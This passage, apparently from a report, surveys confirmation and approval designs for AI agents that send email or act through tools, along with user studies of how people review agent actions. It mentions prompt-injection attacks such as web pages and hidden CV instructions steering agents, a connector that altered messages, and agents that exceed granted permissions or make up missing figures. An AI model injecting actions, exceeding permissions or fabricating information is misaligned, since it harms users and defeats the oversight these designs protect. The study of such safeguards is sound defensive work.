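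ConLeash sets its narrower permissions using four properties of each call: where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what kind of effect the call has. A later call runs without a prompt only if it stays within an earlier permission on all four.

To compare ConLeash with ordinary permissions, the researchers replayed 50 real work sessions from six software developers. In 291 tool calls, the agent went beyond what the user had previously allowed. Ordinary "Always Allow" permissions flagged none of these because they don't check arguments. ConLeash flagged 278. The sessions mostly used tools for files, browsers and code, so the result is weak evidence of how often agents exceed permissions in email.

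Li and colleagues also tested ConLeash with 16 people. Before the study, 13 of them reported using "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. Each participant did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary permission prompts. They chose a standing permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompts, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. (The researchers recruited them through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, so they may not resemble the average user.)

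Li and colleagues treat the higher figure as an improvement, since every ConLeash permission had limits and the program could let 41.9% of tool calls through without another prompt. That seems right for files and commands, but the result is mixed for email, because a call that passes without a prompt may send an email the user never sees. None of the four properties covers what the agent promises in an email, so permission to send Tom files from the budget folder covers both "Here is the March budget" and "I'll cut the travel line by Friday".

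Participants could add their own rules, such as allowing emails only to addresses at one company. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 rules they wrote and failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". It can't yet handle time limits such as "allow for today", which would suit Ana if she wanted the agent to write to Tom freely until the budget was finished. It relies on a language model to identify the properties of each call, so it can misjudge what a permission covers. The design also assumes that connectors can be trusted, so it would not have stopped postmark-mcp.

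Standing permissions work best when the text barely varies, as with a weekly reminder sent to the same five people from a template. Ana could approve the template, the recipient list and an end date, and have the agent ask again if any of them changed. A note to her manager about an overspent budget needs its own approval card.

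## Building the confirmation from the message that will be sent

An approval card for Ana's budget note protects her only if the software builds the card from the email it is about to send and then sends only that email. Designers of digital signatures and online payments faced the same two requirements long before AI agents existed, and much of what they learned applies to email.

### What you see is what you sign

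A digital signature is a value computed from a document and a secret key that only the signer holds. Anyone can use it to check that the document hasn't changed since it was signed. The signature is computed from the document's bits, but the signer sees only what a program shows on a screen. If the program shows one contract and passes another to the signing key, it produces a valid signature on a contract the signer never saw.

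The requirement "what you see is what you sign", or WYSIWYS, rules this out. Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen of Cryptomathic, a security company, coined the term in 1998. Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* describes it as the ability to demonstrate that what the signer reads on the screen is authentic and that they can sign a document only if nobody has tampered with it.

In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call "what you see is what you sign" an "intrinsically wrong" phrase, because a signer sees only one possible representation of the bits. Two programs can display the same file differently. A document with a date that updates itself looks different on Monday and Friday, although its bits and its signature stay the same. A workable requirement therefore has to specify both which bits the signature covers and how software displays them.

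Real systems can fall well short of this. Estonians have made hundreds of millions of electronic signatures, but according to *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture*, people who sign through a browser extension can't verify what they are signing. The website supplies only a hash (another name for a digest), and the signer's key signs that. This is convenient for everyone, but it doesn't protect signers from a website that asks them to sign something they wouldn't agree to. The equivalent for Ana would be a card that read "Approve message 7c41e9?" Her approval would apply to one exact message, but she wouldn't know what it said.

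### A payment code tied to the amount and the payee

European payment law applies the same idea to just two facts. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) explains that remote electronic payments carry a higher risk of fraud, so the payer's approval must be linked to a specific amount and payee. The technical name is dynamic linking. Britain kept a version of the rule, and the handbook of its financial regulator, the FCA, sets out four requirements:

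1. The payer knows the amount and the payee.
2. The authentication code is specific to that amount and payee.
3. The code that the payment provider accepts corresponds to the original amount and payee.
4. Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

Suppose Ana pays a printer's bill of €250. Her banking app shows the amount and the printer's name, and she approves with her fingerprint. In one possible design, the app then computes

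code = *F*(key, €250, printer's account)

and sends the code to the bank. The bank repeats the calculation using the payment it is about to make. If the amount has become €2,500 on the way, the two codes differ and the bank refuses. The regulation doesn't prescribe *F*. It mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as options and leaves the choice of technology open.

When the payer doesn't know the final amount in advance, the European Commission wants the approval to be specific to the maximum amount the payer agreed to. If Alice, who wanted a flight for under $250, had approved that maximum in this way, the $263 charge would have failed. EffectGuard similarly treats an approved list of recipients as a ceiling.

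The payment provider verifies the code, so a program between Ana and the bank can't change the payee without the bank noticing, but an ordinary mail service delivers whatever an authorised program submits. The agent's software therefore has to compare the message with what Ana approved, and anything that handles the message afterwards can still alter it, as postmark-mcp did. To prevent that, the mail service would have to hold a record of her approved version.

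An email also has many more details to protect than an amount and a payee. (The EU is replacing its payment rules. The Council adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026, according to Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, and Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) lists strong authentication among the subjects it covers.)

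### Four conditions for an agent's confirmation

Weng adapts the signing requirement to AI agents and calls the result consent integrity. It has four conditions, including the two about display mentioned earlier.

| Condition | What it requires | For Ana's email |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful rendering | A trusted component computes the display from the action itself | Program code reads the pending email and ignores the agent's description of it |
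| Faithfulness | The display brings out the facts that matter | Ana sees every recipient, the whole note and what the file contains |
| Trusted path | The agent can't draw on the confirmation, cover it or answer it | The card appears in a part of the app that the agent can't reach |
| Binding to execution | No other action can run under the approval | An email with one more recipient needs another click |

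A question in the chat window fails the trusted-path condition, because the agent also writes there and the user can't easily tell its messages from the software's. A card on a web page may also fail if the agent operates the browser, because the agent could click Allow itself. Weng considers a separate channel the strongest option. For Ana, that might be a notification on her phone.

Text from outsiders can influence a confirmation that the agent writes, so Weng's design shows the agent's account of an action only as clearly labeled, untrusted text.

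Faithfulness can't be guaranteed completely, because no program can work out what every possible action will do. Weng proposes that when the software can't tell what an action will do, it should mark the action "uninspectable" and never present it as safe. The aim is to eliminate silent approval bypasses, in which a security-relevant action runs although the software neither showed the relevant fact nor flagged the action. An email card that shows "number of people unknown" beside a mailing list follows the same principle.

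Weng's prototype binds an approval to an action by storing a digest of the approved command and comparing it with the digest of the command about to run. It refused the command in all three tests where the command changed after approval. These tests check that the code works but provide little evidence about a real agent. The prototype doesn't include the trusted path or the barrier that would force every action through the comparison, so an agent with another route to the same tool could bypass it.

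### From a message to a digest

For an email, the whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
record = standard_form(resolve(call))
digest = H(record)
show Ana a card built from record
if Ana approves:
    save the record, the digest, who approved,
    an expiry time and a single-use number

just before sending:
    new_record = standard_form(resolve(call))
    if H(new_record) equals the saved digest
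       and the approval is unused and hasn't expired:
        mark the approval as used
        send new_record
    else:
        show Ana what changed and ask again
```

The software first resolves everything in the call that stands for something else. It expands groups into people, fills in the default sending account, reads the attached file and finds the quoted history. Then it writes the result in a standard form, computes the digest with a function *H*, and builds the card from the same record. After Ana approves, it goes through the first steps again immediately before sending. If *m* is the message at approval and *m′* the message at sending, with *R* for resolution and *C* for the standard form, the email goes out only if

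*H*(*C*(*R*(*m′*))) = *H*(*C*(*R*(*m*))).

The last step sends the record rather than the original call. Otherwise the mail service would resolve the group names and defaults itself, and might get a different result from the one the software just checked. The software can't avoid this for a mailing list run by another organisation, so the record should mark that list as unresolved.

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides for programmers, contains similar code. Its approval holds the digest, the approver's identity, a single-use random number, and an expiry time 15 minutes later. In the example, an agent wants to open a make-up quiz to one student. The teacher approves an object that includes the student's number, the opening and closing times, a digest of the questions, and the conditions that the student has made no attempts and the quiz isn't published yet. Just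 before acting, the program checks the conditions again and confirms that the resolved recipients are still only that student. If anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new request.

For Ana, the equivalent of the "no attempts" condition would be that nobody has written in the thread since the message she is answering. The 15-minute limit would work if she sends the email immediately, but if she approves it on Friday and schedules it for Monday, the approval would have to last until delivery.

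A computer can write the same email in several ways, such as with `cc` before `to`, or with `Example.com` instead of `example.com`. These differences would change the digest and bring up an unnecessary second card. The software can prevent this by using a standard form that puts the fields and recipients in a fixed order, writes domain names in lower case, and lists empty fields explicitly. The standard form has to keep the field labels, because moving Lee from Cc to Bcc changes what Tom can see even though the list of addresses stays the same.

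A standard form can also remove too much. The system that Irshad and colleagues built compares payment amounts by their digits, to ignore unimportant formatting differences. If that means dropping everything except the digits, $20.00 and $2,000 both become 2000. In an email, a rule that ignored punctuation would treat "No, changes are needed" and "No changes are needed" as the same sentence. It seems safest to leave the body as it is and accept an occasional unnecessary card.

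### One added Cc

The record for Ana's email might look like this:

```
from:     ana@example.com
to:       tom@example.com
cc:       (none)
bcc:      (none)
subject:  Re: Spring planning
body:     Hi Tom, here is the March budget. It comes to
          $48,200, about 6% over plan, though two supplier
          invoices are still missing. I can cut the travel
          line by Friday if you need it. Best, Ana
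file:     March_budget_v2.xlsx, attached copy, digest 5d20...
thread:   Spring planning, replying to the latest message
```

Ana approves it. The agent's step then restarts, as steps in LangGraph can, and the new call sets the `cc` line to `priya@example.com` because Priya corrected the spreadsheet. Everything else is identical.

A toy digest shows why the software detects the change. It numbers each letter by its place in the alphabet, from 1 for a to 26 for z, and adds up the numbers for the letters in all the addresses. Tom's address adds up to 155 and Priya's to 176.

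| | Recipients | Toy digest |
|---|---|---|
| Approved email | tom@example.com | 155 |
| Email about to go out | tom@example.com, priya@example.com | 155 + 176 = 331 |

The numbers differ, so the software stops. This toy version would be useless in practice because `mot@example.com` also comes to 155. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing one character alters about half the bits. The chance that two different messages share a digest by accident is roughly 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody has published two messages that do.

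The digest reveals only that something changed. To tell Ana what, the software has to compare the new record with the saved one:

```
This email changed after you approved it

Added:      Cc  Priya Shah <priya@example.com>
Unchanged:  To Tom, the subject, the note and the spreadsheet

[Send to both]   [Send to Tom only]   [Cancel]
```

Ana may be happy to copy Priya, and she can decide in a couple of seconds. The saved record also lets the software recognise a harmless difference, such as a list losing a member Ana never named, and send the email anyway.

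Including the file's own digest in the record catches changes that leave the file name the same. If Priya corrects one figure and saves the spreadsheet under the same name, the file's digest changes, and so does the digest of the whole record. For a link, the record can cover only the address and who may open it, not later edits to the document.

The software should store the digest somewhere the agent can't write to. The model shouldn't handle the digest at all, because Zheng and colleagues found that models can miscopy even a version number.

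### The Verifiable Action Card

Irshad and colleagues implemented their formula for a faithful description in a working browser. Before the agent submits a form, a card shows the form's real destination, recipient, amount and any file. The card appears in the browser's own interface, which web pages can't alter, and its most prominent button is Deny. The card carries a warning if it includes an outside recipient or an amount that the user's instruction doesn't mention, or if the agent is about to submit something when the user asked only for information.

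When the user approves, the browser records the recipient and the amount. As the form leaves, the browser reads both again from the outgoing request. If either has changed, it cancels the submission and shows a new card.

The researchers tested the design on 24 scenarios. In 13, a web page would cause harm if the agent did as it was told, for instance by sending money to a stranger. The other 11 were ordinary tasks such as subscribing to a newsletter or making a payment that the user had authorised. These are the combined results for five models:

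| | Harmful scenarios completed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 78% | 80% |
| Confirmation based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

Without a confirmation, the rate of harmful completions ranged from 68% to 100% depending on the model, though the model at 100% had only seven trials. The card reduced the rate to 0% for every model. It seems to have barely reduced usefulness, since agents failed about a fifth of the ordinary tasks even with no check in place.

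The conventional confirmation asked for approval about as often as the card did but prevented very little, because its text came from the page.

In the experiment, however, a simple rule stood in for the user. With the conventional confirmation, the rule approved the action unless the text contained an alarming word, such as "delete" or "transfer", that was missing from the task. With the card, it rejected every action that carried a warning. The 0% therefore means that the software put a warning on every harmful action that reached the card and detected the payee change made after approval. Real people would presumably have clicked through some of the warnings. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a study with human participants. They also leave systematic tests of changes after approval to future work.

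The card would need more work before it could protect Ana's email. The published procedure has room for one recipient, one amount and one file. It goes through the fields of a form in order, and each address it finds replaces the one before. If a form has Tom in the To field and Priya in the Cc field below it, the card shows only Priya. The comparison at the end is narrower still:

| Change to Ana's email after approval | Would the comparison catch it? |
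|---|---|
| Another address replaces Tom's | Yes |
| Priya appears in the Cc field | Only if that field comes after To |
| "I can cut the travel line" becomes "I'll cut the travel line" | No |
| Tuesday's spreadsheet replaces Thursday's | No |

The warnings would also need adjusting. The system counts a recipient as the user's choice if the address or its domain appears in the instruction. It wrongly blocked none of the ordinary tasks in the test, but those tasks either had no outside recipient or used one the user had supplied. People who dictate an email to an agent tend to say "ask Jo for the invoices" without giving Jo's address. Under the published rule, that email would carry a warning, and if the card warns about half of Ana's emails, she will soon start ignoring the warnings. Looking up "Jo" in her contacts first would remove most of them.

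### The Authorization Closure Graph

The card handles one action at a time. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers longer conversations in which the user changes their mind. Its system puts a program called a mediator between the agent and its tools. The mediator uses the pending call and current records to write a confirmation that shows the tool's name, all the arguments and any important consequences, such as a charge or a refund. To approve, the user must type only CONFIRM. A reply such as "Yes, but make it Saturday" goes back to the agent as ordinary conversation.

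Each approval can be used once, for one unchanged action. If the action or its consequences change, the mediator writes a new confirmation. The mediator uses up the approval before it sends the call, much as *LEANGUARD* does with its reservation.

The confirmation needs to show consequences separately because the call's arguments may not reveal them. In the paper's example, a customer pays for a $348 flight with a $500 certificate that can't be refunded. The call includes the flight and the certificate but doesn't include the fact that the customer will lose the remaining $152. Similarly, the call for an email might list the recipient as `budget-team@example.com` without showing that 40 people will receive it, two of them outside the company.

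The graph in the name records what the user has allowed, what the software has looked up, and which conclusions depend on which. When something changes, the mediator cancels only the permissions that depended on it. Suppose a customer has approved flights for two passengers with a limit of $100 each, then moves one passenger to a day when the fare is $120. The mediator asks about the higher price for that passenger and leaves the other booking alone. If Ana had approved three emails and then corrected the spreadsheet attached to one, she would have to review only that email again.

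Just before an action runs, the mediator checks that every fact *v* it relied on still has the same version number:

version(*v*) now = version(*v*) when checked.

This is stricter than comparing digests of the content. If Priya changes a figure in the budget and then changes it back, the file has a new version, so the graph would require a new approval. The digest would still match the original, and the email would go out. For email, comparing digests seems preferable, because Tom receives exactly what Ana saw.

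Wang and colleagues tested the system with three models on 50 airline tasks and 114 shopping tasks, for a total of 492 runs. They counted a run as unsafe if the agent made at least one change that broke the company's policy or lacked proper permission.

| | Unsafe runs | Share of 492 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with written instructions only | 75 | 15.2% |
| Fixed checks and confirmation of the exact action | 41 | 8.3% |
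| Authorization Closure Graph | 8 | 1.6% |

Agents completed at least as many tasks with the graph as without it in five of the six combinations of model and task type, so the improvement didn't come from agents refusing to act. A language model played the customer, though, and each task ran only once. Two copies of another model judged safety, and a person settled their disagreements.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the confirmation, because the mediator also enforces the company's rules. Some of the unsafe runs involved actions that no customer could have authorised, such as cancelling a ticket that didn't qualify. None of the variants let the agent write the confirmation while keeping the other checks. In the most informative comparison, the mediator still required the user to approve the exact action but no longer required separate approval of its consequences.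 Unsafe airline runs rose from 6 to 18 out of 150, which suggests that showing users the arguments of a call is often not enough.

The researchers also built 936 artificial cases in which permissions or facts changed before an action ran. Keeping the old approval without checking for changes led to an unsafe action in 702 of them. Discarding all earlier approvals avoided every unsafe action, but when the user would answer at most four questions, it reached the right outcome in only 25.0% of cases. The graph also avoided every unsafe action and reached the right outcome in 91.7%.

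The idea of approving parts of something separately predates AI agents. Kubbilun et al. (2005) wanted documents passed around a company to carry signatures on selected parts as well as on the whole, because employees and supervisors have different roles. Similarly, Ana might approve the wording of an email while someone in finance approves the spreadsheet.

### Why messages are easier to show than commands

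Weng's prototype for commands produced the most discouraging results. Of 28,798 normal commands, it marked 87.0% uninspectable, mostly because the program wasn't on its list of trusted tools. Of 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary programs, it let 133 (10.0%) through without any warning, all of which used programs on the trusted list. Many of these were fairly mild, and 85 only wrote files to temporary folders.

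Improving one of the two figures worsens the other. A longer list of trusted tools would produce fewer warnings about normal commands but let more risky ones through. Weng concludes that software which only examines commands before they run can choose how to balance the two but can't avoid the trade-off.

This should work much better for email than for commands. The examples of normal commands involved 6,503 different tools, and each can handle the text after its name differently. A mail account has only a few ways to send a message, such as a new email, a reply or a forward, and their fields are known in advance, so a developer can write code to display each one properly.

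Some parts of an email will still defeat the software, including password-protected files, mailing lists at other companies and documents behind links. Suppose 5% of Ana's 80 emails a month contain something of this kind. She would see four warnings a month, compared with about 70 at the prototype's rate for commands. (The 5% is a guess, and someone who mostly sends encrypted contracts would see far more.)

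### Costs and limits

The calculations take little computing. Weng's analysis of a command took 0.056 milliseconds on average, and the Verifiable Action Card needs no extra calls to a language model. Resolving an email takes longer because the software has to fetch the file, the quoted history and the membership of any list twice. It also needs permission to read the company directory, and an administrator may not want to give every agent that permission.

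The burden on developers is larger. To use the Authorization Closure Graph, they have to write down each tool's arguments, the facts to look up and the consequences that need approval. The confirmation will omit any consequence they didn't think of. For example, if the developer of an email tool didn't know that replies include quoted history, the card and the digest would both leave out that history, and both checks would still pass.

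People can also misunderstand an accurate display, or not read it. Neither the signature rule nor the payment rule solves this. If a fraudster persuades a customer to pay the wrong account, the customer will approve the correct amount and the wrong payee, and the code will be valid.

A digest likewise protects a message from changes whether or not the message is right. If Ana doesn't notice that the card lists Tuesday's spreadsheet, the software will make sure Tom gets Tuesday's spreadsheet. If the agent finds Thursday's version a minute after she approves and swaps it in, the digests will no longer match, and the corrected email will wait until Ana looks at the card again.

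## Whether people notice the difference

Every design so far ends with a person looking at a card. If Ana clicks Allow without noticing that Priya is on the `cc` line, listing her accurately didn't help. The experiments on this question are recent and mostly small, and only some involve messages. They suggest that people catch more bad requests when the display shows more, but still approve a substantial share of them.

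### Four ways to show the same request

Hossain and colleagues ran the most direct test. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and asked each to approve or deny 12 actions an agent proposed, for 960 decisions in all. The tasks covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Half of the actions were legitimate, and the other half broke the user's instructions, as in the invoice example.

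Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

- a short description of the action
- the same description with the exact arguments of the call
- the arguments, the user's original instruction, and a full log of what the agent had done, in time order
- the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence of the action

The ledger quoted the user's instruction at the top and showed the pending action below it, beside the agent's earlier steps. Reviewers also saw a statement just above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. This wasn't labeled a violation, so reviewers had to compare the statement with the instruction themselves.

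| What reviewers saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information, since the rate had already fallen by 22.5 points before the facts were reorganised. The log and the user's instruction appeared together, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. The volunteers were also reviewing someone else's task. Ana would at least roughly remember what she had asked for, so she might do better than they did with the two simpler interfaces.

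The ledger's advantage over the log is uncertain. People using the ledger made 29 forbidden approvals out of 120, compared with 39 for people using the log. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the ledger reduced forbidden approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Because the interval includes zero, the ledger's layout may have had no effect on these decisions. Only 20 people used each interface. The researchers also didn't preregister the study, meaning they didn't commit publicly to their analysis before collecting the data, and they describe the results as exploratory.

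The small fall in legitimate approvals, from 110 to 103 out of 120, could also be due to chance. It would matter if it were real, because most of the emails Ana reviews are fine. Suppose one of her 80 emails a month is bad. At the study's rates, replacing the short description with the ledger would stop an extra 0.31 bad emails a month and hold up an extra 4.6 good ones, or about 15 good emails held up for each extra bad one stopped. That might still be worthwhile, since a wrongly refused email usually wastes a minute and a wrongly approved one can do far more harm. But the rates would probably change outside the experiment, because someone who rarely sees a bad request has less reason to be suspicious.

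### More confident, but hardly more accurate

A clearer display can also make people more confident when they are wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that browses the web. In the third, each participant judged eight answers the agent had given to research questions, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants saw the agent's ordinary log and screenshots for four answers, and for the other four they used a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each.

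Participants judged 72.9% of the answers correctly with the ordinary display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two answers out of 48. They were slightly faster with the new display, taking 221 seconds instead of 233. Their average confidence rose from 4.2 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale, with the largest rise, from 3.6 to 4.8, when they accepted a wrong answer. The study is too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but it gives little reason to assume one.

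The new display put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent had apparently met. The researchers based these marks on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement could get one even if the agent was wrong. They suspect this contributed to the false confidence. The experiment did not involve email, but the same could easily happen on an approval card. "Recipients checked ✓" would reassure Ana even if the check was based on a misreading of her request, whereas she could compare "Cc: nobody" with what she wanted.

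People notice even less when nobody asks them to look for a problem. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete realistic tasks with agents the researchers had manipulated, for instance by hiding instructions in a job applicant's CV. When asked afterwards, 14.1% of participants overall had noticed anything unusual. The paper's headline figure of 8.6% covers only those who saw a single general notice at the start. Before the tasks, 75.9% of participants had said that they often check AI output.

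These were deliberate deceptions, and most participants never had to approve a particular action, so 14.1% is a poor estimate of how often Ana would notice an extra recipient on a card. It may be closer to how often she would notice if an agent mentioned the recipient halfway through a long chat.

### When people review messages

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from medicine, where doctors review AI-drafted replies to patients. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed drafts for 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to address the errors adequately. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered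 the drafts safe.

The physicians knew the subject and could read and edit the entire message. An editable draft shows the body about as faithfully as any display can, so showing the exact words clearly isn't enough.

Doctors seem to be more selective in everyday practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials used few of the AI drafts and had to edit nearly all of the ones they used before sending. A doctor who can ignore a draft may read it differently from one who finds a draft waiting for every patient. Ana is closer to the second doctor because her agent writes all of her emails.

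People also approve things they have noticed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

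The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. The rate varied greatly between actions:

| Unrequested action | Approved by |
|---|---|
| Phone the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 |

Some of the 30 people who allowed the phone call presumably noticed it, and many may have thought it was a good idea. Similarly, if Ana sees the offer to cut the travel line, realises she never asked for it, and decides to leave it in the email, the card has worked. Counting every unrequested action as an error in an experiment will therefore overstate how often people fail to notice.

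### Why people miss a mismatch

Reviewers tend to look for what they expect. Ana asked her agent to send Tom the March budget, so she looks for "Tom" and "March budget", finds both, and approves it. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, or that they could see the evidence they would have looked for themselves. In the third study, people often checked the arithmetic, or whether the screenshots matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. One participant in *Are You Sure?* described checking the first few items and trusting the rest if they matched.

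An omission is harder to find than a wrong word because nothing on the screen draws attention to it. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, gives this as the reason omissions may be particularly difficult for clinicians to identify. "It comes to $48,200, about 6% over plan" reads as a complete sentence, so Ana has to remember the invoices to notice that it has lost "though two supplier invoices are still missing".

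People can also fail to notice when an agent makes up information it couldn't find. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people use an agent to compare the prices of aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it made up an estimate. Only three of the six people noticed.

People also pay less attention when prompts keep coming. Hossain and colleagues summarize research on this from before AI agents existed, including a 2010 field experiment in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when these looked like familiar boilerplate. In a 2012 study of Android phones, few people paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested. But 2013 research on browser warnings found that their effectiveness depended strongly on design.

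Users of AI agents describe similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners report becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents, and in 80 the actions had run under automatic approval. Some of those users had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

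Leaving approval prompts on does little for someone who doesn't read them. Li and colleagues point out that people who always chose "Allow Once" weren't necessarily safer than those who gave standing permission, since few participants read the prompts carefully.

An email agent probably asks for approval less often than one that edits files. Ana's 80 emails a month come to about four per working day. But if the agent also asks before opening documents or moving meetings, the email card becomes one of many similar boxes.

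Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. In a second group in Yan's experiment, a model let eight harmless actions through and left the other ten to the participants, who approved 46.1% of the unrequested ones, slightly more than the 40.3% among people who answered all 18 prompts. A third group wrote their own rules in advance and saw 10.9 prompts on average, but approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The 66.8% isn't directly comparable with the other figures, because this group saw only the types of action for which they had chosen "ask". The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, too short to show fatigue that builds up over weeks.

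### Highlighting and layout

If reviewers look only for what they expect, it makes sense for the card to point out what they don't expect. A label such as "You didn't mention this person" would direct Ana to Priya's name. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Irshad and colleagues tested a card with such warnings, but on a simulated user that followed every one. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants liked the highlighting in the new display, but the display barely improved accuracy. However, it highlighted the evidence behind the agent's answer rather than the places where the answer departed from the request.

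Hossain and colleagues argue that highlighting the destination is enough when the violation is visible in the call itself, as with a prohibited recipient. They didn't test that claim separately, and some of their results make it look optimistic. The ledger showed volunteers both the instruction and the exact action, but they still approved 7 of 40 violations of this kind.

Quoting the user's instruction on the card has somewhat better support. Both interfaces that quoted it led to fewer forbidden approvals, although both also made other changes. In a separate test, the monitoring software caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps when it had the instruction, and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 legitimate actions. Without the instruction, it caught 30 violations and raised 15 false alarms.

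A quotation is less useful when the instruction itself is vague or wrong. For example, "Send Tom the March budget" doesn't rule out a copy to Priya. In one task in *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the instruction mixed up two groups of news articles, so the agent posted to Slack the articles that belonged in a spreadsheet, and vice versa. Participants knew the task's goal and could read the faulty instruction, but only one of six noticed the problem from the chat.

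When the researchers added a diagram of the agent's steps, with a line from each group of articles to its destination, five of six people noticed. Of the layout experiments, this one is the most similar to a misdirected message.

The whole experiment involved 20 regular users of AI agents, who reviewed finished tasks that each contained an error. They judged correctly whether the task had succeeded in 7 of 23 sessions with the chat alone and in 15 of 23 with the diagram. How much the diagram helped seemed to depend on the type of error, though each comparison involved only about a dozen people:

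| Error | Noticed with the chat alone | Noticed with the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Articles sent to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| A required list never created | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| A fictional place treated as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

In the second row, people could see that a branch was missing, which suggests that a good layout can make an omission visible. On an email card, fixed lines for Cc, Bcc and attachments might do the same. The third error was a detail inside a document, which a diagram of steps doesn't show. Similarly, a better layout probably wouldn't help Ana notice that "I can cut the travel line" had become "I'll cut the travel line". Participants in this experiment reviewed the work afterwards, which would be too late for an email, but software could show the same kind of diagram before it sends one.

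None of these experiments varied the order of recipients. The case for listing unusual recipients first, such as the two outsiders on the budget list, rests on the finding that some people check only the first few items. The order should follow a rule she can learn, such as people outside the company first, so that she doesn't see a familiar name at the top and assume the rest are familiar too.

Another option is to list the choices that the agent made for the user. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a display of requirements and assumptions helped people recognise 65% of wrong answers, compared with 39% for a flowchart of the agent's process. Each display came with different questions, so the questions may explain part of the gap. For Ana's email, the list might read:

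```
You didn't specify, so the agent chose:
  File:      the version Priya corrected on Thursday
  Audience:  Tom and Priya, because Priya edited the file
```

The second line gives a plausible reason for a choice Ana doesn't want. This is risky because people in the same study accepted wrong answers when the process seemed reasonable. It might be safer to show the choice and explain it only if she asks.

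### Asking at the right moment

When a card appears just before sending, the user has to check every decision at once. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents should ask for confirmation earlier. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When the final result was wrong, people usually went back through the agent's steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited for it to redo the rest.

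Waiting until the end becomes expensive when a task has many steps. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are all right is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

The researchers built a model that weighs the time each check takes against the expected time lost to finding and redoing mistakes. In one example, five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Once the user has verified the first step, the best schedule is to check the second and third separately and then let the last two run together.

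In a test of the model, 48 people supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Checks during the task reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. These results don't show that people overlooked fewer errors, and none of the tasks was about sending a message.

The idea still seems useful for email. As with the similarly named destinations in Mac's case, the agent could ask "Tuesday's version or the one Priya corrected on Thursday?" before writing anything. Some people in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted more questions like this, preferably in one interruption, so the agent could ask about the file and the audience together.

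An early answer can't replace the final card. In Zhou and colleagues' model, a step stays correct once the user has verified it, and the agent can redo a bad one. But if Ana chooses the file at 9:40, Tom may still write at 9:52 with a different total. The agent also can't redo an email it has sent.

### Whether long cards make people skim

Critics of detailed cards reasonably object that people skim long displays, so each added line makes the others less likely to be read. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier. Participants in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues still found the amount of information overwhelming, although the researchers had designed the new display to be easier to navigate.

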